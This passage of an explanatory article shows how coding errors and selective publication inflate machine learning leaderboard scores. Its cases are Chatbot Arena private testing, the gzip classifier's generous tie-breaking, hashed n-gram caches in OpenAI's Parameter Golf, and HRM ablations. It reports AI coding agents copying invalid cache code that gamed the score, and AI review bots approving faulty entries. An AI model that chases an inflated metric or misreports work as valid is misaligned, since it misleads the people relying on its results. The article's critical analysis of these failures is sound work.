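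Papers also now contain less that a reader can check. Koch and Peterson note that early machine learning papers often plotted learning curves, which show accuracy rising as a program sees more training examples. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these plots. A table gives only one number per system, so a reader can't check whether a series of results fits together, as she could with a curve. In a later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they add that deep learning's opacity made the older forms of judgment harder to apply, which pushed the field further toward scores.

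The gains that reviewers reward are often small enough to arise by accident. *Position* (2026), which argues that ideas should matter more than leaderboard gains, cites earlier work in which changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines a program's chance choices, could outweigh a reported improvement. A modest bug could have an equally large effect.

### A thousand entries, twenty of them faulty

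Suppose 1,000 teams enter the invented animal contest. Without coding errors, their accuracies would follow a bell curve around 91% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so about two-thirds would fall between 90% and 92%. Now suppose 20 of the entries contain an error that adds three points to the reported score.

Look at the entries that report more than 94%, which is three standard deviations above the average. Only about 0.135% of a bell curve lies that far out, so the number of sound entries there is

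980 × 0.00135 ≈ 1.3.

A faulty entry gets three points for nothing, so it reaches 94% if its true accuracy is above 91%. Half of them manage that:

20 × 0.5 = 10.

The faulty share of the top group, which is the group people will read about, is therefore 10 ÷ (10 + 1.3), or about 88%, although the error affects only one entry in fifty overall. Among entries scoring above 95%, the share is about 99%, and the entry in first place is faulty more than 99 times in 100. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the teams with faulty programs are no worse at machine learning than the rest.

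Suppose the organizers then run a check that removes nine faulty entries in ten. About one faulty entry remains above 94%, alongside the same 1.3 sound ones, so about 43% of the top group is still faulty. Only two faulty entries remain in the whole contest, but one of them still takes first place nearly two times in three. The check would have to catch about 98.5% of the faulty entries to bring their share of the top group below 10%.

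These results rest on the assumptions that every error raises scores by the same amount, that errors are equally common among good and bad teams, that true scores follow a bell curve, and that nobody examines the top entries more closely than the others. The size of the error affects the results most.

| Points the error adds | Faulty entries above 94% | Sound entries above 94% | Faulty share | Faulty share after a check that catches nine in ten |
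|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 26% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 71% | 19% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 88% | 43% |

A one-point error is a much smaller problem, and an ordinary check nearly eliminates it. But "one point" here means one standard deviation, and the damage depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of honest scores. On an old benchmark where serious entrants all score within half a point of each other, a half-point bug does as much damage as a one-point bug does in the table. Small mistakes therefore matter most on crowded leaderboards.

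Economists call a related effect in auctions the winner's curse. If many bidders estimate the value of an oil field, the highest bidder probably overestimated it. Similarly, the top entry on a leaderboard probably benefited from luck, so the guarantee for test scores weakens as the number of entries grows.

### Debugging until the number looks right

The calculation started with 2% of entries being faulty, but that figure depends partly on how teams look for bugs. A team that expected 93% and got 85% will assume that something is broken and check the program line by line. If it gets 94.5%, it will start writing the paper without that check.

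Suppose 10% of programs start with an error that lowers their score, and 10% with an error that raises it. The teams investigate disappointing results and fix four in five of the errors behind them, but they don't investigate pleasing results. Of the finished programs, 2% still have an error that lowers the score and 10% have one that raises it. Ordinary, conscientious debugging has made score-raising errors five times as common as score-lowering ones.

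People who measure things for a living guard against this habit with Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It is named after Tony Twyman, who worked on measuring television and radio audiences in Britain from the 1950s, according to Amplitude's *Using Twyman's Law to Avoid Red Herrings in Product Analytics*. Companies that test changes to their websites by showing two versions to different visitors now use it as a working rule, and a standard handbook on such tests has a chapter about it, *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020).

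In the handbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes how this worked at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A few hours after engineers began testing a change to how advertisement titles appeared, an automatic alert warned them that revenue was too high. These alerts usually mean a serious bug, such as a program that records each sale twice or a page so broken that only the advertisements show. Kohavi, who also worked at Airbnb, has estimated that about nine times in ten when he challenged a surprising result at either company, he and his colleagues found a flaw that invalidated it.

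The Bing result was one of the exceptions. The change did raise revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the company confirmed this by repeating the experiment several times over a long period. A result that looks too good should still be checked, even though it may prove correct. Bing had an alarm for such results, and someone was paid to respond to it. A machine learning team that beats the record by a surprising margin has the same reason to be suspicious, but the wide margin will also get its paper accepted.

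### Twenty-seven versions of one model

In the invented contest, each team entered once and everyone could see all 1,000 scores. A single company creates the same selection effect when it enters many versions of its system and publishes only the best result, but outsiders see only one score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that this was happening at Chatbot Arena, which had become the most influential leaderboard for language models. Anyone can type a question there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, on the assumption that each model's results are a fair sample of what it can do. The study covered about two million contests, involving 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories.

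Singh and colleagues found that the operators of LMArena let some companies test versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and they found none from academic laboratories. The operators promise in their policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard from the data they release, but Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the website themselves to spot the private versions.

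"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena that tested how much a company could gain by trying several versions of a model privately. The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the gap between the identical copies. A company that published only the higher of those two scores would have gained places through luck.

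Private testing also gives companies data, because they can record the questions users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of everything users typed, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

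Several authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than they expected. They disclose this, and it gives them a motive, but it doesn't change what the two identical copies scored.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators disputed several claims. They argued that the bias from picking the best version disappears quickly, because people keep voting after the release and a lucky start averages out. They promised to state publicly that every company may test several versions. If a company has tested more than ten at once, they will mark the released model's score "provisional" until it has received 2,000 new votes.

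The sharpest dispute was over a simulation. Singh and colleagues write in their summary that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text they give about 50 points for twenty versions. These can't both be right. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators replied that they had simulated 50 identical versions and found negligible differences. They said the 100-point figure came entirely from how much Singh and colleagues had assumed the versions' scores would vary.

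If the margins of error on the two identical copies' scores are the usual 95% ones, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about ten points. The highest of 27 identical versions would then score roughly 20 points too high on average. That excess is far below 100 points, but it is enough to move a model up several places. It would shrink as new votes came in.

The operators are therefore probably right about luck, but their answer works less well when the versions really differ. If a company picks the version that Arena voters like best, fresh votes will confirm the choice, and the score will stay high even if the model is no better at anything else. The software developer Simon Willison made a related criticism of the operators' first reply, which said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. He was disappointed that the reply skipped the main point, which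 was that companies could choose the winner from dozens of candidates and quietly drop the rest.

Picking the highest-scoring of 27 versions does not require faulty code. But a company that picks by score alone will choose a version that benefited from a mistake in the company's testing just as readily as one that is better, and outsiders will not see the other 26, which might have revealed the mistake.

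### More eyes on the winner

The calculation above treats every entry alike, but on real leaderboards the top entry gets more scrutiny. Rivals study it because they want to beat it, and users try it out. A faulty entry in first place has hundreds of readers, while one in 400th place may never attract a second. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went to second place on Chatbot Arena, users were puzzled because it did not seem that good to them. The likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use. In Singh and colleagues' audit, a competitor with a grievance did work that no referee had done. Outsiders also found the bug behind the record scores of a text classifier built on gzip, a file-compression program, after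 those scores had made it famous.

This kind of checking also takes little work for its effect. In the invented contest, a careful reader can clear the top group of faulty programs by reading about eleven of the 1,000 entries.

The history of ImageNet is the best evidence for this argument. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, points out that the benchmark reliably supported better models for nearly a decade despite intense competition. Other teams built on the winning entries with their own code and data, which checked those entries more thoroughly than any reviewer could have. If most of them had won because of bugs, the gains would have vanished in the other teams' programs, and progress would have stalled.

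This sort of checking, however, requires access and time. The researchers who extended the ImageNet winners had papers and, often, code. Maverick's users noticed something odd because Meta had released a version that they could compare with the score. When a company releases neither its model nor its scoring code, outsiders have nothing to rerun. Companies also get their headlines on launch day, before anyone else can check the result.

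## How has faulty code produced record scores?

In July 2023 a paper reported that the file-compression program gzip could sort texts by topic better than a well-known neural network. In March 2026 entrants in an OpenAI contest reported scores so good that their small programs seemed to predict unfamiliar text almost perfectly. Both results came from the way the code computed the score, and because the code was public, outsiders could find the lines responsible.

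### Gzip against BERT

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, proposed a classifier that needs no training. On six data sets of familiar kinds, they reported results close to those of neural networks trained from scratch. On five less familiar ones, four of them in languages with few digital resources, they reported beating BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a very large amount of text. The claim spread fast, and the code collected more than 1,500 stars in a few days on GitHub, the main site for sharing programs, according to Opitz (2023) in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*.

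Gzip saves space by storing a repeated string of characters once and pointing back to it. Two texts on the same subject share more strings, so they usually compress better together than two unrelated texts do. Zhiying Jiang, the paper's first author, gives an example in the blog post *gzip+kNN*. A sentence about a tiny flying robot and a sentence about a swimming medal each compress to 72 bytes. Joined to another sentence about a flying microrobot, the robot sentence gives 122 bytes and the medal sentence gives 130. The method turns such lengths into a distance between two texts x and y:

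distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y)).

C is the compressed length of a text, and xy is the two texts joined together. Dividing by the larger compressed length keeps long texts from having a large distance to every other text.

To label a new text, the program measures the text's distance to every training text, picks the k nearest, and takes a vote among their labels. Jiang and colleagues used k = 2. A common rule of thumb is to set k to the square root of the number of training examples, and Jiang explains that they wanted one value that would also suit their smallest experiments, which had five examples of each label (the square root of five is about 2.2).

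If the two neighbors share a label, the program assigns that label to the text. If they don't, the vote is tied, and the program needs a rule for breaking the tie. The code behind the published scores used a generous rule that counted the text as correctly classified if either label was correct.

Suppose a test has 100 texts. For 50 of them both neighbors have the correct label, for 20 exactly one does, and for 30 neither does. The generous rule gives

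50 + 20 = 70%.

A program that doesn't know the answers has to guess between the tied labels, and it guesses right about half the time:

50 + 20 × ½ = 60%.

A rival with a true accuracy of 65% would score below the first figure but above the second. Only the second, 60%, is an accuracy a user could get in practice, because picking the right label out of a tie requires already knowing it.

Rerunning the original code would not have exposed the problem, since the rule is part of the code. Ken Schutte, who reimplemented the method, pointed out on his blog that the published figures amounted to "top-2" accuracy, the share of texts for which at least one of the two neighbors had the right label. Opitz then recalculated the scores under both rules, and also with a single neighbor, which makes ties impossible. The BERT figures below are from the original paper.

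| Data set | Gzip, generous rule | Gzip, random tie-breaking | Gzip, one neighbor | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Filipino texts about dengue | 99.8% | 85.1% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Gzip beats BERT in every row under the generous rule but loses in every row with random tie-breaking. Random tie-breaking gets half of the ties that include the correct label wrong, so doubling the drop in accuracy gives the share of the test made up of such ties. For Kirundi that is 2 × (90.5 − 80.7), or about 20%, as in the invented example. On Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, gzip fell from 48.4% to 33.1%, so these ties made up nearly a third of the test.

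The Filipino row has a separate fault. Opitz found that the training and test texts appeared to be identical, presumably because of an error in loading the data. Each test text's nearest neighbor was therefore its own copy, which explains the 99.9% with one neighbor. With two neighbors, the second sometimes had a different label, but the generous rule still counted the answer as correct because the copy's label was right. The leak also affected BERT, so this row cannot show which method is better. Random tie-breaking lowers gzip's score to 85.1%, and a reader who saw only that figure would have less reason to suspect the data.

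Opitz also tested whether compression offered any advantage by replacing gzip with a few lines of code that list the distinct words of four or more letters in each text and measure how much two lists overlap. With the Filipino data excluded, this word-overlap distance beat gzip on five of seven data sets under fair tie-breaking, and its average score across the seven was 1.4 points higher. In one test with 100 training examples per label, it finished in about five minutes, while gzip took almost sixteen hours. A simple linear classifier trained on word counts averaged 87.8%, close to BERT's 88.1% and far above gzip's 73.0%.

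In *gzip+kNN*, Jiang rejects the word "bug". Jiang writes that the code computes the best accuracy the method could reach if every tie were resolved in its favor, and that an appendix to the paper says so. Jiang and the coauthors also applied this rule to the other nearest-neighbor methods they tested, so comparisons among those methods were even. BERT does not vote among neighbors and so gained no such advantage, and Jiang concedes that comparing gzip's upper bound with other methods' ordinary scores was unfair. Jiang also calls leaving out the random and worst-case figures a mistake.

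The post also explains that the authors avoided random tie-breaking because its results vary with luck. They would have needed to run each of 85 small experiments five times, for 425 runs. The extra runs are unnecessary because, as Opitz shows, the expected score with two neighbors is exactly halfway between the score when every tie breaks well and the score when every tie breaks badly. In the invented example, that is 60%, halfway between 70% and 50%.

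Jiang's corrected results support part of the claim. With all the training data, gzip with random tie-breaking comes first on only one of the five unfamiliar data sets, the Chinese news collection SogouNews. It remains competitive on Kinyarwanda and Swahili but does badly on Kirundi and on a repaired version of the Filipino data. With five examples per label, Jiang still finds that gzip beats every rival on four of the five, but in Opitz's figures for that setting, gzip scores 27.7% on Kirundi and BERT scores 38.6%. Scores from so few examples depend heavily on which ones the program draws, so neither result is conclusive. Jiang now considers the gzip classifier "overhyped" but still defends the theory behind it.

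Whether the rule was a bug matters much less for judging the score than for judging the authors. A reader could have learned from the appendix what gzip's accuracy meant, but the results table listed it next to BERT's accuracy even though the two numbers measured different things.

### Parameter Golf and why probabilities must sum to one

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026, had a more complicated score and a much larger error. Entrants had ten minutes to train a language model on eight H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI, and the model and its code together could total at most 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, the vast majority of whom mentioned using AI coding agents.

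People entered the contest by opening a pull request, a public proposal to add files to its GitHub repository. Each one contained their code and a score they had computed themselves, and anyone could read and copy it as soon as it was posted. OpenAI's staff checked and reproduced the small minority of entries that they put on the official record leaderboard. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, collected 1,810 submissions and found 61 with verified scores.

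A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The contest scored each prediction as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had given to the token that came next. The result is 0 bits if the model gave that token a 100% chance, 1 bit at 50%, and about 6.6 bits at 1%. The overall score, bits per byte, is the total number of bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a retrospective on the blog of an entrant called leon2k2k2k, notes that a model with no knowledge, which treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely, would score exactly 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best accepted entry scored 1.0565.

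A model's loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token, and this is a fair measure only if its probabilities for all the possible next tokens add up to one. A model that gives more probability to one token then has to give less to the others, so its loss is higher when one of the others appears. Suppose four tokens are equally likely to come next. A correct program gives each of them 0.25, so its loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. A faulty program gives each of them 0.9, for a total of 3.6, so its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, whichever token appears. Dividing each 0.9 by 3.6 brings the probabilities back to 0.25 and the loss back to 2 bits.

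The program has predicted nothing, even though its score of 0.15 looks like excellent prediction. The score doesn't show this because the formula uses only the probability of the token that appeared at each position. It ignores the probabilities of the other tokens, so their sum could be anything.

### How the cache broke the rule

The trouble began with a sensible idea. Web pages repeat themselves, with the same menus, cookie notices and names coming up again and again. A program can keep a table, called an n-gram cache, of which tokens have followed each short run of tokens in the text it has already scored. When a run comes up again, the program shifts some probability toward whatever followed it before. The cache's estimate for a token is the number of times that token followed the run, divided by the number of times the run occurred. The program then mixes this estimate with the model's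 own:

final probability = (1 − α) × model + α × cache.

The weight α sets how much the cache counts in the mixture. The cache takes up none of the 16 megabytes because the program builds it during scoring. If the model's probabilities and the cache's each add up to one, so does the mixture.

Entrants took two shortcuts to make this fast. First, they stored the counts in a hash table, because a table with a separate place for every run would be enormous. A formula assigns each run, and each run followed by a given token, to one of about four million slots. Unrelated entries sometimes land in the same slot and their counts merge, which is called a collision. Second, they computed the cache's estimate only for the token that came next, instead of for all 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary.

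Each shortcut does little harm alone. With an exact table, looking up only the right token gives the same answer as looking up all of them, because the counts of the tokens that followed a run add up to the number of times the run occurred. If there are collisions but the program looks up every token, it can divide each estimate by the total. With both shortcuts, collisions can inflate the right token's count, and the program never looks up the other counts that would reveal the error. Suppose the slot for some run shows 15 occurrences, and collisions have left a count of about 14 in the slot for that run followed by any given token. The program looks up only the right token and gives it a probability of 14/15, or about 93%. It would have found about 93% for each of the other 1,023 tokens too.

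An organizer who posts as valerio-oai had looked at this part of the code. On March 25, *Podracing* (newjordan, 2026) reported 1.0461 with a cache and 1.1202 without it. The organizer closed the entry because its logs were missing and another step seemed to break the rules, but liked the cache and encouraged a new submission. The organizer also said the code seemed to assume the next token was known and calculated the blend only for that token. This looked like a way of saving time, so the organizer expected a full calculation to give a "quite similar" score, which would have been true if the table were exact.

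### From 1.05 to almost zero

Scores fell quickly after that. lukacf's *Record* (2026) and Asukabot0's *Record* (2026) appeared the same day, and both used shorter runs when a longer one had no match and trusted the cache more when the model was unsure. Five more followed within another two days: ndokutovich's *Record* (2026), shinegami-2002's *0.8128 BPB* (2026), travispchen's *Record* (2026), Idan3011's *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (2026) and RoyiRa's *Record* (2026). The table's no-cache scores for travispchen and RoyiRa also leave out some extra training that their programs did during scoring.

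| Entrant | Bits per byte without the cache | Reported bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| newjordan | 1.1202 | 1.0461 |
| lukacf | 1.1159 | 1.0243 |
| Asukabot0 | 1.1271 | 0.9674 |
| ndokutovich | 1.1216 | 0.9633 |
| shinegami-2002 | 1.1218 | 0.8128 |
| travispchen | 1.1337 | 0.5466 |
| Idan3011 | 1.1478 | 0.3922 |
| RoyiRa | 1.1271 | 0.1003 |

The eight models themselves barely differ, scoring between 1.11 and 1.15. Nearly everything else in the last column comes from code that runs during scoring.

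The size of the gains fits the collision explanation. In shinegami-2002's log, one of the eight chips scored about 7.75 million tokens, so a table of 4.2 million slots would end up with nearly two entries per slot. RoyiRa's program shared its counts among all eight chips, which raises that to about fifteen. Lookups in a fuller table more often find a large count for any token, and RoyiRa's was by far the lowest of the eight scores.

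OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the contest's list of entries, includes a reported score of 0.00000035 bits per byte for March 27. Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress the text. The test text was about 151 million bytes long, so at that score all of it would fit into about 53 bits, less space than seven letters take up.

### What the entrants checked

The entrants followed the contest's rule that record claims must come from three training runs with different random seeds. RoyiRa's three runs scored 0.1003, 0.1002 and 0.1003. hypery11's *Record* (2026) reported 0.6672, 0.6673 and 0.6667, a smaller spread than the differences between ordinary models trained with different seeds. Agreement like this is good evidence against luck, but each entrant's three runs went through the same scoring code and shared its error.

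lukacf repeated the experiment with a different method of compressing the model, got nearly the same result over four more seeds, and concluded that the cache's benefit was robust, but the new runs kept the faulty part of the code. lukacf advertised "100% autonomous research" in the title, and the entry describes how an AI agent took the idea from first hypothesis to submission in twelve experiments, with a full record of the dead ends. A note with the code says that the mixture formula adds up to one, which is true only if the cache's own estimates do, and nobody had added them up.

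Asukabot0 removed parts of the system one at a time, a test known as an ablation. The score was 1.1271 with no cache, 1.0336 with a simple one, 0.9825 with shorter runs as a fallback, and 0.9674 with the variable weight. These results show which piece of code lowered the reported score, but not whether the score was still meaningful.

### Copying the winner

Other entrants' agents began to copy the cache almost at once. GitHub shows code changes from other people's projects beneath any pull request they mention, and one such note, written on March 26 with an Anthropic model, appears under hypery11's entry. It describes an instruction file for agents with "URGENT" in its name, gives a predicted immediate improvement from 1.119 to about 0.67, and makes the cache the "single highest-priority task". According to a later note from the same project, an agent had written in the project's shared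 memory that it should ignore the urgent file and stick with 1.1194. Someone deleted that passage. The agent's figure was the valid one, but this may have been luck, since the note doesn't give the agent's reason.

Entrants did look for bugs in caches that had failed to help. After Asukabot0's score appeared, Fraser-Greenlee wrote that the earlier failures "had specific fixable bugs" and made a rewrite the top priority. Another entrant, anthony-maio, replaced a failed version with one that copied Asukabot0's settings, increasing the slots from 65,000 to four million and removing a step that smoothed the counts. It isn't clear that the earlier versions were correct. But a correct cache would have given little or no gain, and by then entrants took a small gain as a sign of a mistake and revised their code to try to match the faulty score.

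### The ruling and the rerun

On March 27 valerio-oai disallowed the hashed caches. The organizer explained under many entries that the caches "do not renormalize correctly" and that they look ahead to the next token to mix the probabilities, which leaks test answers. Both objections describe the same mechanism. An entry could still use a cache if it computed the mixture for the whole vocabulary.

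Idan3011 had tried to do this. The previous version of that entry scored 0.2722. Idan3011 suspected that collisions were inflating the result, rewrote the code to look up all 1,024 tokens, and got 0.3922, describing the difference as the "collision premium". The entry's checklist declared that the probabilities were now normalized. But the new code still divided by the wrong number. Its formula was

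cache estimate = (count for the token + 2 × model's probability) ÷ (count for the run + 2).

For the estimates to add up to one, the denominator must contain the sum of the counts for all 1,024 tokens. That sum would equal the count for the run if there were no collisions, but collisions can make it far larger. If the count for the run is 10 and the 1,024 counts add up to 3,000, the estimates sum to 3,002 ÷ 12, or about 250.

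AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, corrected the denominator, retrained the model and got 1.5134, compared with 1.1474 for the same model without the cache. By then Idan3011 had also found the error, confirmed that "the entire n-gram gain" came from collisions, and withdrawn the entry.

Once the cache's estimates were corrected to add up to one, it was nearly useless. It supplied half of each final probability, so at worst it could halve the probability of the right token, which adds one bit per token. Tokens in this vocabulary average about 2.4 bytes, so the cache could raise the score by at most about 0.42 bits per byte. It raised the score by 0.37, although before the correction it had appeared to cut the score by two-thirds.

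The rerun required the same eight chips as the original entry. Other entries didn't need a rerun, because the entrants had published the score without the cache next to the headline score. A contestant who posts as MatoTeziTanka reviewed dozens of entries with the help of AI tools, and pointed out to ndokutovich that the cache accounted for the entire difference between 1.1216 and 0.9633. ndokutovich agreed, confirmed that the code used the forbidden construction, and closed the entry. The two scores were enough to identify the cache as the source of the gain, but someone had to read the code to establish that the gain was invalid.

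Anthony Maio, an entrant, calls the ruling a "rug pull" in *Return to the Competition*. He complains that the organizers banned the caches retroactively, on the day he published an article about his first score below 1.0. His complaint about the timing is fair, since two days earlier an organizer had encouraged people to pursue the idea, but it doesn't justify the scores.

### Reviewers that disagreed

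Automated reviews reached opposite conclusions about the same formula. In April MatoTeziTanka recommended closing the entries by lukacf, shinegami-2002 and travispchen because their code built the next token into the lookup. The same account recommended accepting hypery11's entry, which used the same formula. An AI agent had read the whole program for that review and quoted the suspicious line, but concluded that it was "the correct n-gram counting pattern". It argued that the probability of a token is the count for a run followed by that token, divided by the count for the run. This is right for an exact table, but the agent had overlooked collisions, as valerio-oai had on March 25.

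A program that sorted entries by patterns in their code classified AnirudhRahul's rerun as a purely neural submission with no cache and recommended merging it. But the purpose of the rerun was to show that a cache had failed, and the folder holding the code had "Ngram" in its name. The review included a warning that the classifier might have missed something.

The successful reviews contain weak arguments too. The review of shinegami-2002 treats a match rate of 99.99% across the scored positions as a "smoking gun", because that rate would be impossible for runs of seven tokens. But the program fell back to runs as short as two tokens, and with a small vocabulary nearly every pair of tokens has occurred before in several million tokens. The match rate therefore adds little support to the verdict, which was right because the code contained the forbidden lookup.

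After the ban, Maio adopted a technique called SLOT, which adjusts a small add-on to the model during scoring. He asked seven AI models to review his code, and all seven named the same three bugs. He fixed them one by one, and each fix made the score worse. He concluded that "seven models were wrong" and that the only truth is the number the scoring script returns. But fixing a real bug also makes the score worse if the bug was improving it, so his test could not show whether the models were wrong.

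His own technique, SLOT, shows the danger because, as he explains, it tuned its add-on on the same tokens that it then scored. More tuning improved his score from 0.9462 to 0.6633 (lower is better), and he wondered where optimization ends and memorizing the test begins. He then wrote a legitimate version that tuned only on text it had already scored. He calls the result a small improvement, but this version got 1.1775, slightly worse than the 1.1602 his model got without SLOT.

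### The error returns in bytes

In response to such disputes, entrants and organizers wrote down four conditions in a public discussion. The probability of a token may depend only on earlier tokens, the probabilities must add up to one, a program must score text before learning from it, and it must score each token only once. In late April, a new group of entries broke the condition that probabilities add up to one in another way.

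These entries combined the language model with PPM-D, an old compression method that predicts text one byte at a time. The model predicts whole tokens, so the entrants had to convert its probabilities into probabilities for bytes. They gave each byte of an n-byte token with probability p the value p^(1/n). These values multiply to p, so the score is exactly right with PPM-D switched off. But when n is greater than 1, p^(1/n) is larger than p. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, gives an example with three tokens. Two are two bytes long, begin with the letter a, and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single letter b, with a probability of 0.5. The first byte then gets √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 for a and 0.5 for b, a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

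The report compares the two ways of scoring on the same model. The model alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D with the faulty conversion appeared to improve this to 1.032, but with the correct conversion, which adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with a given byte, the score worsened to 1.121. One of the faulty entries was leon2k2k2k's own, and leon2k2k2k credits another participant, sharpobject, with the original argument. This error was harder to spot than the hashed cache because turning off the new component, which is the natural check, restored the old score exactly.

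### A leak on the last day

The contest's final upset involved the data rather than the probabilities. On April 30 a new entry took the record at 1.0576, and within hours several others reported scores as low as 1.043. According to leon2k2k2k's retrospective, these entrants had all prepared their data with the same script, which contestants had been copying from one another for some time. The test set was documents 0 to 49,999 of the collection, so training should have started at document 50,000. The script started it at document 10,000 by default, so the training data included four-fifths of the test set.

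The leak lowered scores by only 0.011 to 0.015, probably because a tiny model can't memorize much in ten minutes of training. A gain of that size looks like ordinary progress at the end of a hard contest, but it was more than ten times the 0.001 by which the winning entry beat the previous valid record. Most of the people who submitted affected entries had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. Eight days earlier, the person who submitted the 1.043 entry had noticed and repaired the fault, but it returned the same day.

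### What the referee caught and what got through

Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no verified entry below 1.0, so the impossible scores never became official records. OpenAI reproduced the results on its leaderboard, but that alone would not have kept ndokutovich's cache off it, because rerunning the program should give 0.9633 again. The caches stayed off the leaderboard because people argued about the code in public until an organizer ruled on it.

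OpenAI says in its account of the contest that it could not inspect every submission by hand and keep the leaderboard moving, particularly when hundreds arrived in a day. Its staff built a triage bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for a person to examine. They observed that when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and "continued down the same invalid path".

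The faulty scores may also have distorted research about the contest. To learn which techniques helped, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average scores of entries that used each technique with the average scores of those that did not. They excluded 48 entries below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into them. But the cutoff lets through scores such as Asukabot0's 0.9674 and ndokutovich's 0.9633, and nearly all of the PPM-D group, which reported between 0.90 and 1.014. Only a minority of the scores in the study came from the verified leaderboard.

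The study's main finding is that mixing in n-gram predictions helped more than any other technique. Even among strong entries, those with the fallback kind of cache scored 0.080 lower on average, and those with the PPM-D mixture also did better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar warn that their comparisons are not controlled experiments, but still conclude that n-gram blending improved entries that were already competitive. Some of that advantage probably comes from the error itself. Another entrant reported a gain of 0.0029 from a properly normalized n-gram method, about one twenty-seventh of the 0.080 difference, and leon2k2k2k found that PPM-D made a model worse once the probabilities were valid.

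## Can a correct score support a wrong explanation?

The record scores in Parameter Golf were invalid because the programs miscalculated them. In other cases the score is correct, and outsiders who run the code get about the same score, but the authors' explanation is wrong because the idea they credit contributes little. Researchers usually find this out through ablation, which means removing parts one at a time.

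### A network modeled on the brain

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) presented a small neural network, HRM, that solved puzzles on which much larger systems did badly. HRM has 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while large language models have billions. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-1. In each task, a program gets two or three pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

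HRM has two modules, each with an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the high-level state. The high-level module then updates its state once, using the new low-level state. The network runs this cycle twice and computes its answer from the high-level state. Wang and colleagues compare the high-level module to slow, abstract planning in the brain and the low-level module to fast, detailed work.

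All this runs inside an outer loop. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the correct one, adjusts the parameters, and starts another pass from the states where the last one ended, up to 16 times. This technique is called deep supervision. A learned halting rule determines when the loop stops.

Wang and colleagues also trained a Transformer, the standard network design behind language models, with the same number of parameters as HRM. HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1, and they attributed the gain to its hierarchical design and halting rule. Their comparison changed at least two things at once, and they published no ablation table to separate the effects.

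Wang and colleagues did offer evidence from neuroscience. They measured how many independent directions each module's state varied in, and found about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one. This ratio of about three is similar to the 2.25 that other researchers had measured between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The two figures were nearly equal in an untrained copy of the network, so training had produced the difference. But a difference between the modules need not raise the score, and they themselves call this evidence correlational.

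### Taking HRM apart

The paper spread widely, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM itself. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, compared with about 41% on the public ones. ARC Prize considers a nine-point drop on the high side of normal, and says that a system overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. With only 100 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 32% by about nine points either way. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize does not count as meaningful progress.

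ARC Prize also approximately reproduced the public score, so the performance claim was reasonably accurate. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI laboratory Ndea, then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change to the system | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Use one Transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
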